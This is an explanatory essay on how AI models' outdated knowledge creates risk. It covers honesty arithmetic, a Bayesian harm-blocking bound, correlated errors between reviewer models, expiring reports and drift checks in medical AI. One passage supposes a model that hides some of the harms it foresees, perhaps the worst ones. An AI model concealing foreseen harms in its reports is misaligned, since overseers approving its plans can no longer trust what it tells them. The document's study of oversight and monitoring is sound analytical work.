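Averaging the rates at which different facts change also causes errors. Suppose half the facts in a group never change and the other half change twice a year on average. The average rate is once a year, which implies that 71% of the facts will have changed after 15 months. Only about 46% will have, because the stable half stays correct.

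### How much risk honesty removes

Most outdated beliefs do no harm. Suppose that one change in fifty would make the plan harmful. With 20 facts and a 5% chance of change for each, the risk of a harm that the model can't foresee is then about 2%. Suppose there is also an independent 4% risk of a harm that the model can foresee. A person who approves the plan without any report faces a total risk of

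1 − 0.96 × 0.98 ≈ 5.9%.

If the model always reports the harms it foresees, the risk falls to 2% when it answers "none foreseen." More honesty can't lower the risk further, because the model already reports everything it expects.

The table extends this example to other ages and to models that report only some of the harms they foresee. It shows the risk that remains after a model answers "none foreseen".

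| Share of foreseen harms the model reports | At the cutoff | 15 months later | 30 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| All | 0% | 2.0% | 3.8% |

Fifteen months after the cutoff, raising the model's honesty from 90% to 100% would remove 0.4 percentage points of risk, while correctly looking up half of the 20 facts just before acting would remove about one point. At the cutoff, all of the risk comes from harms the model foresees, so only honesty matters.

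The table counts every harm equally, but a model that hides some of the harms it foresees may be hiding the worst ones. If so, going from 90% to 100% honesty matters more than the table shows.

### The Bayesian oracle bound

An overseer could use a deliberately pessimistic estimate of harm instead of a model's best guess. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, studied whether such an estimate could come with a mathematical guarantee. They imagine a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks it if the estimated chance of harm is too high.

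The program considers many theories of how the world works. As data arrives, it updates each theory's posterior probability, which is proportional to the theory's initial probability times the probability of the data under that theory. The researchers compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority could outvote the right member, so the program uses the highest estimate of harm from any theory that is still credible.

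Their simpler bound assumes that every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution. It also requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with a starting probability above zero. Let τ̃ be the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted chance of harm. With enough data,

P(harm | action, true theory, data) ≤ P(harm | action, τ̃, data).

The proof does not establish how much data is enough.

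If the true theory is missing from the candidate theories, the program may never settle on an answer. The researchers give the example of a fair coin and a program that considers only two theories, that the coin favours heads or that it favours tails by the same amount. The program switches infinitely often between being almost certain of one theory and almost certain of the other.

They also prove a bound for data whose distribution changes over time. Here a theory describes the whole sequence of observations, including any changes along the way. The program keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds throughout the sequence:

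P(harm | action, true theory, data so far) ≤ the highest estimate among the theories kept.

The simpler bound assumes that new observations come from the same distribution as the data, so a world that changes after the data ends doesn't meet its assumptions. The bound for changing data can still apply, but what it guarantees depends on how the true theory describes the change. Suppose an electrician rewired the SmartVault's storeroom after the system's training ended. The true theory might give a 1% chance that someone has rewired such a storeroom since June. Given only the data up to June, the true chance of harm is then 1%, and the program's estimate will be at least that high. The guarantee holds, but an operator who accepts a 1% risk still locks the cleaner in.

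Alternatively, the true theory might specify that an electrician rewires this storeroom on 14 August. The harm is almost certain under that theory, so the program would block the plan if it kept the theory. But data from before June fit an otherwise identical theory without the rewiring equally well, so they can't make the true theory more probable relative to that one. If the true theory's starting probability is one in a million and δ is 5%, α must be below one in 20 million. The program would then also have to keep equally probable theories in which something else had changed, such as one where locking the doors sets off the sprinklers, and it would end up blocking almost everything.

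Bengio and colleagues found a similar trade-off in an experiment in which an agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards. Any reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. When α was close to 0, the program rejected nearly every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the program rejected few actions and explosions were frequent.

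Unlike a language model with frozen weights, their program also keeps updating on new data, which would include the rewiring if somebody reported it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, states this limit. It proposes training a predictor on a fixed dataset to match the beliefs of an ideal reasoner who has seen the same data. The paper argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but it measures danger against the ideal reasoner's beliefs, not against the real world. Harms from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data are out of scope, and an outdated belief isn't an error by this measure, because an ideal reasoner with the same old data would share it.

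To explain why dangerous predictors should be rare, they describe a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause serious harm, it would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the chance of making all of them would be 1 in 10^20,000. They say this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. The probabilities of errors caused by an outdated belief would not multiply in this way. If the safety warning for a drug changed after the cutoff, the predictor could make the same mistake with all 100 users, with roughly the same probability as the warning having changed.

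### Overseers with newer knowledge and overseers without it

ELK addresses cases where the model knows more than the person overseeing it. For recent events, the overseer often knows more, as with the building manager who had paid the electrician. If the manager mentions the new wiring before asking for a report, an honest model has the fact it needs. If the manager waits to read the report, they may not notice the mistake, because the report may not mention the wiring.

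People's knowledge of recent events is also patchy. The manager knows about the electrician but probably not about a security flaw that researchers found in the lock's software last week. A list of the facts a plan relies on, sorted by how quickly they change, would let several people each check the facts they know about.

Because this takes time, developers may ask a second model to review the plan instead. If both models' knowledge stops before a change and neither looks it up, their agreement is not evidence about that change. Using a reviewer from another company may not help. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra have stated cutoffs about a month apart, so both are likely to miss a rule that changed in July 2026. Opus 5 would be a more useful reviewer for Opus 4.5, whose stated cutoff is a year earlier.

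Models from different companies also make the same mistakes about things they could have learned. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on three datasets, the largest covering 349 models. Pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer, and pairs of more accurate models did so more often. If that pattern continues, replacing both the planner and the reviewer with better models will make their remaining errors more alike.

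In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and each of three Claude models shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict. The excess was statistically significant for two of the three pairs, but the test had only 46 questions.

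Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The correlations stayed about as high after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong. The human figure may also come from a different kind of question.

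None of these studies measures how many of the shared errors were outdated beliefs. They are evidence that models from different companies are less independent than they appear, and that a shared cutoff is one problem among several.

A reviewer can make up for an old cutoff by consulting a current record, but an incomplete record can be worse than none. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check answers that cited internet technical standards. Each model saw the titles, dates and summaries of an older and a newer document, but no statement that one had replaced the other. In some tests it also saw a line from a record of replacements. With a correct record, the models caught nearly every answer that cited a replaced document, as a simple lookup would have done. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that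 it wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as "in force".

| Reviewer | Caught from the two documents alone (of 24) | Caught with the faulty record as well (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The models also caught fewer replaced documents when the line read "no replacement recorded", even though that was true. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The test covers only one collection of documents, but it shows that "checked against the record" can mislead a reviewer who doesn't know how complete the record is.

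### What a dated report should contain

The ageing formula needs each fact's age and rate of change, and a useful report would supply both. It should give the date for which each belief holds, list the facts the model checked, with the date and source of each check, and identify the facts that change quickly. An honest report from the SmartVault before it locked the doors might have looked like this.

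| What the answer "no one will be trapped" assumes | Evidence | How it might change |
|---|---|---|
| The lock command leaves the storeroom open | Training footage up to June, not checked since | After any electrical work |
| The staff exit opens from the inside | Training footage up to June, not checked since | After any work on the doors |
| The cleaner is in the storeroom | Live camera, this evening | Within minutes |

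The manager could have corrected the first row, but a general warning that the model's training ended in June would have left out the storeroom.

The report should also state when it lapses. If r is the largest acceptable chance that any of its n facts has changed, and the facts are independent with constant rates, the report lapses after

t = −ln(1 − r) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

years. Suppose a report rests on 19 facts that each change once in 25 years on average and one that changes once a year, all checked today. With r at 10%, the report lapses after about three weeks. If the agent checks the fast-changing fact again just before acting, the other 19 allow about seven weeks.

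The time runs from the date the model's beliefs describe, not from when it writes the report. If nobody has checked the 19 slow facts since a cutoff 15 months ago, there is a 61% chance that at least one has changed, so the report has lapsed before anyone reads it. A limit on the risk of harm is more practical here. If one change in fifty makes the plan harmful and the owner accepts a 2% risk, the report lapses about 16 months after the cutoff, which leaves roughly a month to use it.

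Known dates and events should override the formula. A report on a rental contract should lapse when a new tenancy law takes effect, and the vault's report whenever an electrician works in the building. Renewing a report also requires new information. If someone asks the same model the same question without giving it anything new to read, an honest model has no reason to answer differently, and extending the expiry date would only make the old answer look current.

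Software can fill in the dates and enforce the expiry more reliably than the model can, because models often misreport their cutoffs and judge elapsed time poorly. Training on dated text might make the model's own dates more accurate. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues want most training text stored as records that a named source made a claim on a particular date, but they specify requirements rather than a finished method. Even a dated report will omit any assumption the model never considered.

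### Review dates in medical AI

Hospitals face a similar problem with AI tools that read scans or predict illness, since patients, equipment and treatments change after developers train the tools. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy drift. In *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy*, they recommend automatic alerts and monthly or quarterly reviews by data scientists, clinicians and ethics experts. One suggested trigger is a population stability index (PSI) above 0.25. The PSI compares a tool's current patients with its original ones:

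PSI = Σ (current share − original share) × ln(current share / original share),

where the sum runs over groups of patients. If the share of patients with a fever rises from 20% to 50%, the PSI is about 0.42 and the alert goes off. If it rises to 40%, the PSI is about 0.20 and nothing happens, although the share has doubled.

The PSI can't detect a rule change that leaves the patients the same. If a new guideline withdraws a treatment, the same people arrive with the same symptoms and the index stays at zero, but the tool's advice is out of date. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* lists updated treatment guidelines as a cause of "concept drift", a change in how patients' data relates to their outcomes. To catch it, somebody has to follow the guidelines or compare the tool's advice with later results.

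A review date is also weaker than an expiry date. If a hospital misses a quarterly review, the tool keeps running, whereas a report past its expiry date stops counting until someone renews it. The closest medical equivalent to an expiry date is in *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, which recommends periodic re-validation with a named owner and "stop rules". Stopping a tool has drawbacks too, as when the Michigan hospital lost its sepsis alerts during the pandemic. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume that withholding a prediction is the cautious choice, and note that cases where withholding is risky need separate treatment.

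Even scheduled reviews seem to be rare. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had plans for surveillance after deployment. Automation can also remove existing checks. According to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, hospitals that let AI report normal X-rays without a radiologist lose their usual audits of disagreements between readers. The paper suggests having radiologists re-read a random sample.

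Language models are harder to monitor because they produce free text. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* says that the EU's AI Act and medical-device rules require monitoring but don't appear to specify measures of drift for free text. It suggests that each hospital keep a set of reference cases and regularly score the model on them. This would catch a change that the developer makes to the model. But a model with frozen weights will keep scoring about the same, however old its knowledge gets, until a clinician updates the correct answers.
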